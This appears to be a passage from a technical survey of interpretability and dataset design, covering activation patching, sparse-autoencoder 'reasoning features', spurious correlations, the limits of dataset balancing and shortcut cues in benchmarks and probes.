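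Copying activations along a single direction at the first number's position gave the predicted wrong answer in 94% of new examples. The direction was trained on 128 other examples. An earlier direction, trained on only 16 examples, worked on all 16 but on only 68.8% of new ones, so testing on separate examples matters here as much as it does for probes.

Their score can still miss some copying. When they patched all the activations at the last digit of the second number from "55 and 70" into "55 and 33", the model answered 30. The 3 comes from the corrupted prompt and the 0 from the clean one, but this counts as a success because the score depends only on the first digit. Because the first digits always differ, these patching results also can't show whether the model compares whole numbers or just their tens digits.

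### Fixed pairs in a shared benchmark

If each research group chooses its own corrupted prompts, the results are hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIB* that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. If it replaces a name with a random one, for instance, the task becomes choosing the right name over the random one. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark therefore fixes the corrupted prompts for every item.

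Each John-and-Mary sentence comes with eight variants. To find circuits, the benchmark uses the variant in which a third person is the giver, so no name is repeated. To separate the giver's name from its position, it uses the three swaps that complete the crossed design. Every name is a single token in all the models tested, and the private test set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

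Another task uses prompts about a city's country, continent or language. Half of the prompts are about the attribute that a patch is meant to change, and half are about a different one, so the patch should change the answers in the first half and leave the rest alone. This tests both sensitivity and invariance. A patch that copies everything about another city will change answers that should stay the same. In Gemma 2 2B, copying the full activations scored 48% for the continent, averaged over layers, and a method that trains directions for this purpose scored 75%.

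Even with a fixed set of prompts, the benchmark isn't neutral between methods. Circuits found with the corrupted prompts scored better than circuits found by replacing activations with their averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the benchmark also uses corrupted prompts to score the circuits. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite evidence that changing what replaces the activations can reverse the ranking of methods. They also argue that the field relies on a few standard tasks because good pairs are hard to build, so their software generates pairs from a user's own data.

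### When an average hides a slice

Patching studies usually report the average effect over many pairs, but an average of 0.3 can mean 0.3 on every pair, or 0.6 on half of them and zero on the rest. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, describes a case of the second kind. A feature of a model's activations that seemed important for the whole John-and-Mary task was involved only in sentences where the giver's name comes first ("John and Mary ... John gave"), not in those where it comes second ("Mary and John ... John gave").

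The same note describes steering vectors that shifted a model's answers smoothly on average but moved a significant fraction of individual examples in the wrong direction. If a vector raises the probability of the desired answer by 0.4 on 70% of prompts and lowers it by 0.2 on the other 30%, the average gain is still 0.22.

Reporting the spread along with the average shows that the effect varies across input pairs, but not what it varies with. An experimenter who searches many subgroups for one that explains the variation may find a pattern that is due to chance. With a crossed set, the experimenter has chosen the subgroups in advance and can report the effect in each cell.

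A claim can also hold throughout a narrow test set and fail just outside it. Bakalova and colleagues tested a simple circuit in which Gemma processes each example in the prompt separately and then combines the results. On three of their five tasks, this circuit kept at least 85% of the full model's accuracy, which suggests that connections between examples hardly matter there. On harder prompts, designed to be ambiguous between two tasks, those connections became crucial.

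### Features found by contrasting two bodies of text

Patching compares two prompts at a time. Researchers also compare thousands of texts of one kind with thousands of another and look for parts of the activations that respond more strongly to one kind. They often do this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of *features*. A single number in the activations often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers hope each feature will respond to just one.

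The autoencoder turns the activations h into a longer list of feature values z, most of which are zero. It then rebuilds h by adding up the features' directions (the columns of a matrix W), each multiplied by its value. In a common version, training minimises

‖h − Wz‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises using many features or large values. A larger λ gives a sparser description.

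Several studies have looked for reasoning inside language models by choosing features that respond much more to text with step-by-step reasoning than to other text. But text with reasoning also contains phrases such as "wait" and "let's break this down", so a feature could pass this test by responding to the phrases.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set out to separate the two. Their reasoning texts were worked solutions to hard maths problems and, in a second collection, reasoned answers to general questions. The other texts came from a large collection of mostly web text. They cut all of these to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest value in each text, so differences in length couldn't affect the maximum. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size:

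d = (average on reasoning texts − average on other texts) / pooled standard deviation.

The candidates were the top 100 features for each combination of model, layer and reasoning collection. Their average d was between 0.68 and 1.04, so the two kinds of text typically differed by about one standard deviation.

### Injected tokens

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated it most strongly in the reasoning texts, then inserted a few of them into the non-reasoning texts. They tried putting three tokens at the front, scattering them through the text, replacing existing words with them, and adding short phrases or tokens together with the words that usually precede them. A text about gardening with "wait" inserted three times still contains no reasoning, so a feature that tracks reasoning shouldn't respond much to it.

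The table shows how many of the 100 candidates responded in four of the 22 combinations, using the insertion method with the strongest effect on each feature.

| Model and layer | Reasoning texts | Large effect (d ≥ 0.8) | Medium (0.5–0.8) | Small (0.2–0.5) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | Maths | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | General | 33 | 8 | 15 | 44 |
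| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | Maths | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | Maths | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |

Across all 22 combinations, between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded. That range includes small effects, which are weak evidence that a feature is mainly a word detector. The effect size also measures the rise in activation from its level in the unaltered text, so a feature's activation could rise clearly and still be well below its usual level in reasoning text. Large effects are stronger evidence, and 23% to 66% of the candidates in the Gemma 3 and DeepSeek models showed them.

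The choice of texts probably raised these figures. Worked maths solutions differ from web pages in subject, vocabulary and layout as well as in reasoning, so candidates could have been selected for any of these differences. Comparing reasoned and direct answers to the same questions would remove some of the differences other than reasoning and might yield better candidates.

### Counterexamples and paraphrases

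For each combination, Ma and colleagues took up to 20 features that did not respond to injected tokens and tested them with text written by Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini was given the places where a feature was active and proposed a pattern the feature might respond to. It then wrote text that fits the pattern but contains no reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning text that keep the meaning but avoid the pattern.

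Together with the original texts, these fill the four cells of a crossed design:

| | With the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning** | Worked solutions | Paraphrased solutions |
| **No reasoning** | Injected tokens and written counterexamples | Ordinary web text |

The original comparison used only the top-left and bottom-right cells, where the cue and reasoning go together. The other two contain the conflict items.

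A counterexample counted if the feature exceeded half of its maximum value on the original reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted if the feature stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each. None of the 248 features tested this way in the Gemma 3 and DeepSeek models qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "I need to figure out" or to the formal style of "We are given".

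Ten rounds of deliberate searching can show that a feature makes mistakes, but not how often, so a feature that distinguished reasoning from other text 95% of the time could still fail. Gemini also made the final classification, and it's hard to be sure that all its paraphrases preserved the reasoning or that its counterexamples contained no reasoning. Measuring each feature's AUROC on a fixed set with all four cells would show how badly it fails.

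### Why sparsity might favour cues

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem about why an autoencoder might capture a cue rather than the behaviour that accompanies it. They assume that activations for reasoning have two parts. One is a cue, such as the presence of "wait", that always points in the same direction. The other varies from text to text and spreads randomly over many directions, because people can express the same reasoning in many ways. They also assume that the autoencoder already has a feature for each of these directions.

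With the formula above, the best value for each feature is its true size reduced by λ/2, or zero if the true size is smaller than λ/2. Suppose λ = 1, so the cut-off is 0.5. A cue of size 2 then gets a feature value of 1.5. If the varying part also has a typical total size of 2, but spread over 100 directions, its typical size in each direction is 2/√100 = 0.2, and only about one direction in 80 gets a nonzero value. By the theorem's bound, the autoencoder keeps at most 1.4% of the varying part's energy (its squared size), compared with 56% of the cue's. For a fixed λ and total size, the bound falls exponentially as the number of directions grows.

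The theorem describes an idealised autoencoder, and Ma and colleagues use it to motivate their tests, not to explain how training works. This autoencoder favours anything that occupies few directions, whether or not it is a word. If a model had one stable direction for "this step was wrong, go back", the autoencoder would keep it as easily as the direction for "wait".

### Steering, and what counts as a reasoning feature

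The main evidence on the other side comes from steering. Ma and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 in which strengthening such features made a model's reasoning longer and its answers more confident. They reply that a feature for "wait" could do this without representing any reasoning, because strengthening it makes the model write "wait" more often, and a model tends to reconsider after writing "wait". This explanation is reasonable, but it still implies that the features can influence how a model reasons, and Ma and colleagues agree that they can be useful for controlling models.

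Their own steering experiment is inconclusive. They strongly amplified each of the top three features in Gemma 3 12B and tested the model on AIME (a mathematics competition) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Test | Nothing amplified | Feature 0 amplified | Feature 578 amplified | Feature 1053 amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 26.7% | 10.0% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| GPQA | 37.9% | 20.2% | 33.3% | 13.6% |

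Amplifying two of the features cut GPQA accuracy by about half or more, although the paper's abstract calls the changes minimal. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the amplification may have stopped the model from giving usable answers. Amplifying a random direction by the same amount would show whether the drop was specific to these features.

The dispute also depends on what should count as a reasoning feature. Ma and colleagues require a feature to respond reliably to reasoning and much less to other text, to not respond to phrases that merely sound like reasoning, and to stay stable when someone rewrites the text without changing its logic. These requirements are fair for the claim that one feature represents reasoning in general, but they seem too strict for narrower claims. For example, a backtracking feature should be inactive in a solution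 that goes straight to the answer, but it could still be part of how the model reasons. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out features that mix a cue with some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning spread over many features.

A harder problem is that their labels describe the text, not what the model does with it. The model may not need to reason to follow a worked solution that someone else wrote, and it might have to reason to predict the next word of an ordinary web page. A feature that perfectly tracked the model's own reasoning could therefore fail to match these labels. Testing for such a feature would require pairs of prompts that look alike but differ in how much the model has to work out before it answers.

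## Can a stimulus set ever be free of shortcuts?

The designs described so far remove particular cues. Whether a set could be free of every shortcut depends partly on which correlations count as spurious, and researchers disagree about that.

### Competing definitions

Statisticians usually call a correlation spurious if changing one of the two variables wouldn't change the other. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and light at night, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but the correlation is stable and could be useful for prediction.

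*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates spurious correlations that exist in the world from those that a dataset introduces. Waterbirds tend to appear in front of water, so a more representative sample of photographs would still contain that correlation, but it would remove a correlation between waterbirds and a signature that just happened to appear mostly on their photographs.

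Gardner and colleagues proposed the strictest definition with their word-by-word test. They call a task a *competency problem* if no single feature, such as a word, carries any information about the label. With two labels, that means P(label | word) = 0.5 for every word. They argue that language understanding is such a task because the meaning of a sentence comes from how its words combine. By this standard, even the link between "amazing" and praise is spurious.

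Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this treats very different correlations alike. Suppose the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, so that "pizza" predicts praise, as "amazing" does. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "The pizza was amazing" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" doesn't. It's also much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism. The correlation with "pizza" is therefore more likely to fail on new data.

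Eisenstein makes this precise with a small grammar that generates reviews of pizza and sushi. A parameter α sets how strongly food correlates with sentiment, and the probability that a pizza review is positive is (1 + α)/2. At α = 0.6, 80% of pizza reviews and 20% of sushi reviews are positive, but changing the food in any review wouldn't change its sentiment.

A word can also matter without predicting anything:

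| | "delicious" | "disappointing" |
|---|---|---|
| **"The pizza was"** | Positive | Negative |
| **"The pizza wasn't"** | Negative | Positive |

If these four reviews are equally common, neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label on its own, but changing either word reverses it. In most other mixtures, at least one of the two words helps predict the label. An uneven mixture doesn't have to come from bias, because people who enjoyed a pizza call it delicious more often than they say it wasn't disappointing. So a set of natural reviews will almost never meet the strict standard.

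Eisenstein concludes that researchers can't identify the harmful correlations by counting words and need knowledge of the task. The best targets are features that predict the label even though changing them wouldn't change the label, such as the actors' names in a film review. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, makes the related point that two causal models can produce exactly the same training data but differ in which feature will stay reliable, so no statistic computed on that data alone could tell them apart.

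### Necessary but not sufficient

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, divide spurious features into two kinds. One kind is irrelevant to the label. In a review that calls Spielberg's new film brilliant, replacing the director's name leaves the review positive. The other kind is needed to determine the label. The premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" have the label contradiction, but with "not" blanked out, a reader can no longer tell what the label should be.

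Joshi and colleagues describe the difference with two probabilities. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that an item's label would change if the feature changed. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to an item with a different label would produce the label in question. The director's name scores low on both. "Not" has high necessity for contradiction but low sufficiency, because many sentences contain "not" without contradicting anything. Joshi and colleagues call a feature spurious to the extent that it isn't sufficient, so both features count as spurious. But a good model should ignore the name and use "not" together with the rest of the sentence.

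How one can test for a shortcut depends on whether changing the feature should change the answer. For a name that has no bearing on the answer, changing it and checking that the answer stays the same is a fair test. That test doesn't work for "not", or for the words that a premise and hypothesis share, because changing those often should change the answer. The tester has to keep the feature and change something else, which can introduce new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues show how much this can matter with two tests of the overlap shortcut. RoBERTa-large, trained on MNLI, correctly classified 56.2% of the non-entailed items in HANS, but 93.6% of the non-entailed items with high overlap in MNLI's own development set.

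The HANS items use constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences with "probably", so some of the failures may come from unfamiliar grammar. But the MNLI figure could overstate a model's ability, because the model might get many of those items right with the simple negation rule that covers about half of the exceptions in MNLI's training data.

Necessary features also make probe results harder to interpret. When Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on data where word overlap didn't predict the label, a linear probe could still detect high overlap with 91.5% accuracy, compared with 90.5% after ordinary training. Removing overlap from the model's representations made the model much worse at the hardest items. A model has to register which words two sentences share to compare them properly, so finding that information in its representations isn't evidence of a shortcut.

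### The argument that balancing can't succeed

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing training data, whether by adding items or filtering them out, can't remove all spurious correlations, and that we shouldn't want it to.

Their argument starts from a training set of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' standard. A model could fit it by learning what the words mean or by memorising the four pairs. A model that has memorised "very good" as positive will get "not very good" wrong, and will have no basis for classifying "good" alone. Ruling this out would require balancing pairs of words too, and by the same reasoning, longer combinations.

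The next step is that balancing combinations can destroy what the model is supposed to learn. In the exclusive-or function, the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1:

| First input | Second input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a task has two inputs, and neither predicts the answer alone, but the pair determines it. Balancing the pairs would mean adding each row again with the opposite answer, which would leave nothing to learn. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all signal from a dataset. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate amount of balancing could remove every spurious correlation while keeping enough signal.

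Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that even if balancing removed every spurious correlation, a model trained on the balanced data would lack useful defaults. People leave much of what they mean unsaid, and readers fill it in with what is usually true. In 2022, the sensible answer to "Who is the president of the U.S.?" was Joe Biden. With "The year 2019" as context it was Donald Trump, and with "The West Wing, season 1" it was Josiah Bartlet. People are usually happy to receive a gift, though not always. If the training data made happy and unhappy recipients equally common, a model couldn't learn which to assume when the reaction isn't stated. They make an exception for social stereotypes, where they don't want a model to have a default. They also accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalization.

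The first step is sound, but the example depends on a very small set. Adding "not very good" to the training data would expose the memorised pairs with no need to balance them.

Balancing pairs of features doesn't always remove the signal. Suppose a test set contains every combination of three binary inputs equally often, and the answer is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. No pair of inputs predicts the answer, but all three together determine it. Some combination of features must always determine the answer, or the items wouldn't have right answers. The target computation itself uses such a combination, so no useful set can be free of everything that predicts the answer. A set can only be free of particular rules that a researcher has distinguished from the target computation.

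Schwartz and Stanovsky also describe an arms race in which dataset builders filter more aggressively and larger models then solve the new sets within a year or two. Scores rose from 47% to 93% on HellaSwag, from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande and from 47 to 88 on DROP. These increases alone don't show that the models found subtler cues, because the models could also have become better at the tasks. Chandak and colleagues' classifier later scored 87% on HellaSwag from the endings alone, which is independent evidence of cues in that set.

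### Which parts apply to tests and probes

The argument about defaults mostly doesn't apply to a set used only for testing, because the model isn't trained on it. A researcher can include as many questions about *The West Wing* as about the real president without changing the model's default answer about who is in office. The exception is a test of default knowledge itself, since a researcher testing whether a model has learned that gifts usually please people has to let gifts predict happiness in the test set.

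The loss of signal isn't a problem for a test set either, because its items need correct answers, but no model has to learn the task from them.

Leftover combinations of cues are still a concern, but a smaller one. A model that hasn't trained on the set, or on similar data, can't have learned its peculiarities. For instance, the code words that Feng and colleagues planted in SNLI would be useless to a model that had never seen which pairs went with which label. That model can benefit only from shortcuts it learned elsewhere, such as a preference for long answers.

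A probe learns from the stimulus set, so it can pick up the set's peculiarities, even when the set has equal numbers of positive and negative examples. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that probes fitted on such balanced sets often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that predict the concept but aren't necessary for it.

Linear probes help limit shortcuts because they can't use an exclusive-or of two cues unless the model's activations already represent that combination. The activations may represent it, however. The online discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* describes experiments in which linear probes could tell whether exactly one of two unrelated conditions held, such as that a statement began with "Alice" and that it contained "not". One participant tried something similar with product reviews and got above 90% for each condition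 but at most 75% for the combination. A probe that only detected whether at least one condition held would also get 75%, so that attempt isn't evidence for the effect.

If models do represent such combinations, holding a cue constant is risky when fitting a probe. Suppose no statement in the fitting data contains "not". The labels for "the statement is true" are then identical to the labels for "the statement is either true or contains 'not', but not both". A probe that followed the second rule would be wrong on every negated statement. Some participants in the discussion replied that activations vary more with basic features than with combinations, so a probe would mostly follow the basic feature. That would explain why probes often work fairly well on new kinds of text. Still, a safer way to fit a probe is to vary the cue, so that each answer appears both with and without it.

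### Failures in practice

In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) show how balancing one factor can succeed or fail. They replaced the top of each image of a handwritten digit with red or blue noise and trained networks to tell whether the digit was smaller or larger than 5. They tested the networks on images where the added cues didn't predict the answer.

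| Training data | Accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Colour predicts the answer | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Colour balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Colour balanced, but the position of a green cross still predicts the answer | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| A hidden factor balanced, but colour depends on both that factor and the answer | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Balancing worked well when colour was the only cue. In the third row, the data still contained a second cue. In the last row, the hidden factor was balanced across the classes, but colour was not. The noise was blue if the digit belonged to one class or the hidden factor was present, and red otherwise. If the four combinations of class and factor are equally common, the factor doesn't predict the class, but red noise appears with only one class, so a rule based on colour gets 75% of the images right. An audit that measured colour itself would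 reveal the problem.

Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing can also create a correlation that the original data lacked. Suppose a product review is helpful if it is detailed or if an expert wrote it, and experts tend to use a certain word. To stop that word from predicting helpfulness, we could delete unhelpful reviews that lack it. But unhelpful reviews all lack detail, so among the remaining reviews, those without the word tend to be more detailed than those with it.

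Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to detect blond hair in real photographs. About 7% of the men in the collection had blond hair, compared with half of the other people. Balancing hair colour and gender raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below the overall accuracy of 83.9%.

Compton and colleagues found similarly mixed results when they equalised disease rates between hospitals. Adding a second hospital's X-rays had lowered the worst group's accuracy in 47 comparisons. Equalising the rates helped in 45 of these, but it beat training on one hospital alone in only 33 of those 45. The second hospital's X-rays had helped in the other 61 comparisons, and equalising the rates did harm in 26 of them.

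Much of that harm probably came from deleting images. When Compton and colleagues kept the amount of data the same, accuracy fell in 16% of tasks instead of 27%. Another reason is that knowing the hospital can help a model interpret an image even when the hospital doesn't predict disease by itself. For example, a pale patch might suggest disease on one hospital's scanner but not on another's.

Removing one shortcut can make a model worse on some items, because two shortcuts sometimes cancel out. Alavi analyses this with a linear model in which each feature adds or subtracts a fixed weight. Suppose the weights are 2 for the animal in a picture, 2.5 for the background and 1 for a watermark. If the background points to the wrong answer and the watermark to the right one, the total is 2 − 2.5 + 1 = 0.5, and the model is correct. Training on edited pictures that make the watermark uninformative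 removes its weight, so the total falls to −0.5 and the model is wrong. Alavi proves that, in this linear model, covering more shortcuts in this way never lowers accuracy in the worst group. Training need not cover every shortcut, provided that the weight on the animal exceeds the combined weight of the shortcuts that remain.

### Stronger models and less natural items

A set that passes an audit today may fail with a stronger classifier. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) found that Qwen3 32B scored 13 points above guessing when it saw only the answer options. But longer reasoning doesn't seem to uncover many more cues. Balepur and colleagues found that reasoning before answering improved options-only accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and that giving GPT-5 Mini more time to reason raised its accuracy only slightly.

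They also show how hard some of these cues are to anticipate. A question about demonstrating an exothermic reaction had a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as its options. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, and the model then chose the bottle as the odd one out, which was the wrong answer. The fix worked for this item, but someone had to read the model's reasoning to find the cue.

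Filtering more aggressively can make a set less representative of the task. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that removing the examples one model already solves can eliminate phenomena that the task requires. If that model handles passives well, for example, the filtered set may contain few of them, and nobody would notice if another model struggled with passives. Phang and colleagues also say that a filtered set must still reflect the ability being measured, ideally with diverse examples.

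Writing new items has a similar drawback. Balancing the pizza reviews perfectly means using "not disappointing" as often as "delicious". A model might do worse on such a set because the wording is unusual, so it makes sense to report results on ordinary reviews as well.

### Alternatives to more balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest adding richer contexts instead of removing correlations. A model that has seen "amazing" only in praise should still understand "not amazing". Examples with negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor could teach it how context changes a word's usual effect. In a test set, the same contexts provide conflict items, which need not make up half the set.

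They also propose letting models abstain or ask for more information. They gave a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought". The surprise could be pleasant or unpleasant, but the model labelled the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence, perhaps because of "great" and "surprise". The model had no "unclear" option, so relying on a cue carried no penalty. A test can include such sentences and offer that option. It also needs enough clear items that a model can't do well by always abstaining. The unclear items shouldn't be recognisable by their length or wording.

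Their third proposal is to train models on a few examples or none, instead of a large labelled set, so that they have less chance to learn annotators' habits. Dataset builders could then put their effort into larger test sets, which give more precise results. Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge that a model can still learn spurious correlations from its original training text.

Another option is to use several sets with different cues. For example, Joshi and colleagues compared two overlap tests, only one of which contains unfamiliar grammar. This helps only if the sets differ in the cues that matter, and two sets written by the same people following the same instructions may well have the same flaws.

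Researchers can state in advance which cues a set rules out, how they measure each one and how much predictive power they allow to remain. Alavi offers a formal version of this for trained models by setting an upper limit on a model's error when the data shifts in ways that a listed set of edits can produce. To calculate the limit, people must check a sample of the edits, because some will have changed the correct answer by mistake. The limit doesn't cover shortcuts outside the list or several edits applied to the same item, so a list of cues should also name the combinations the researchers checked.
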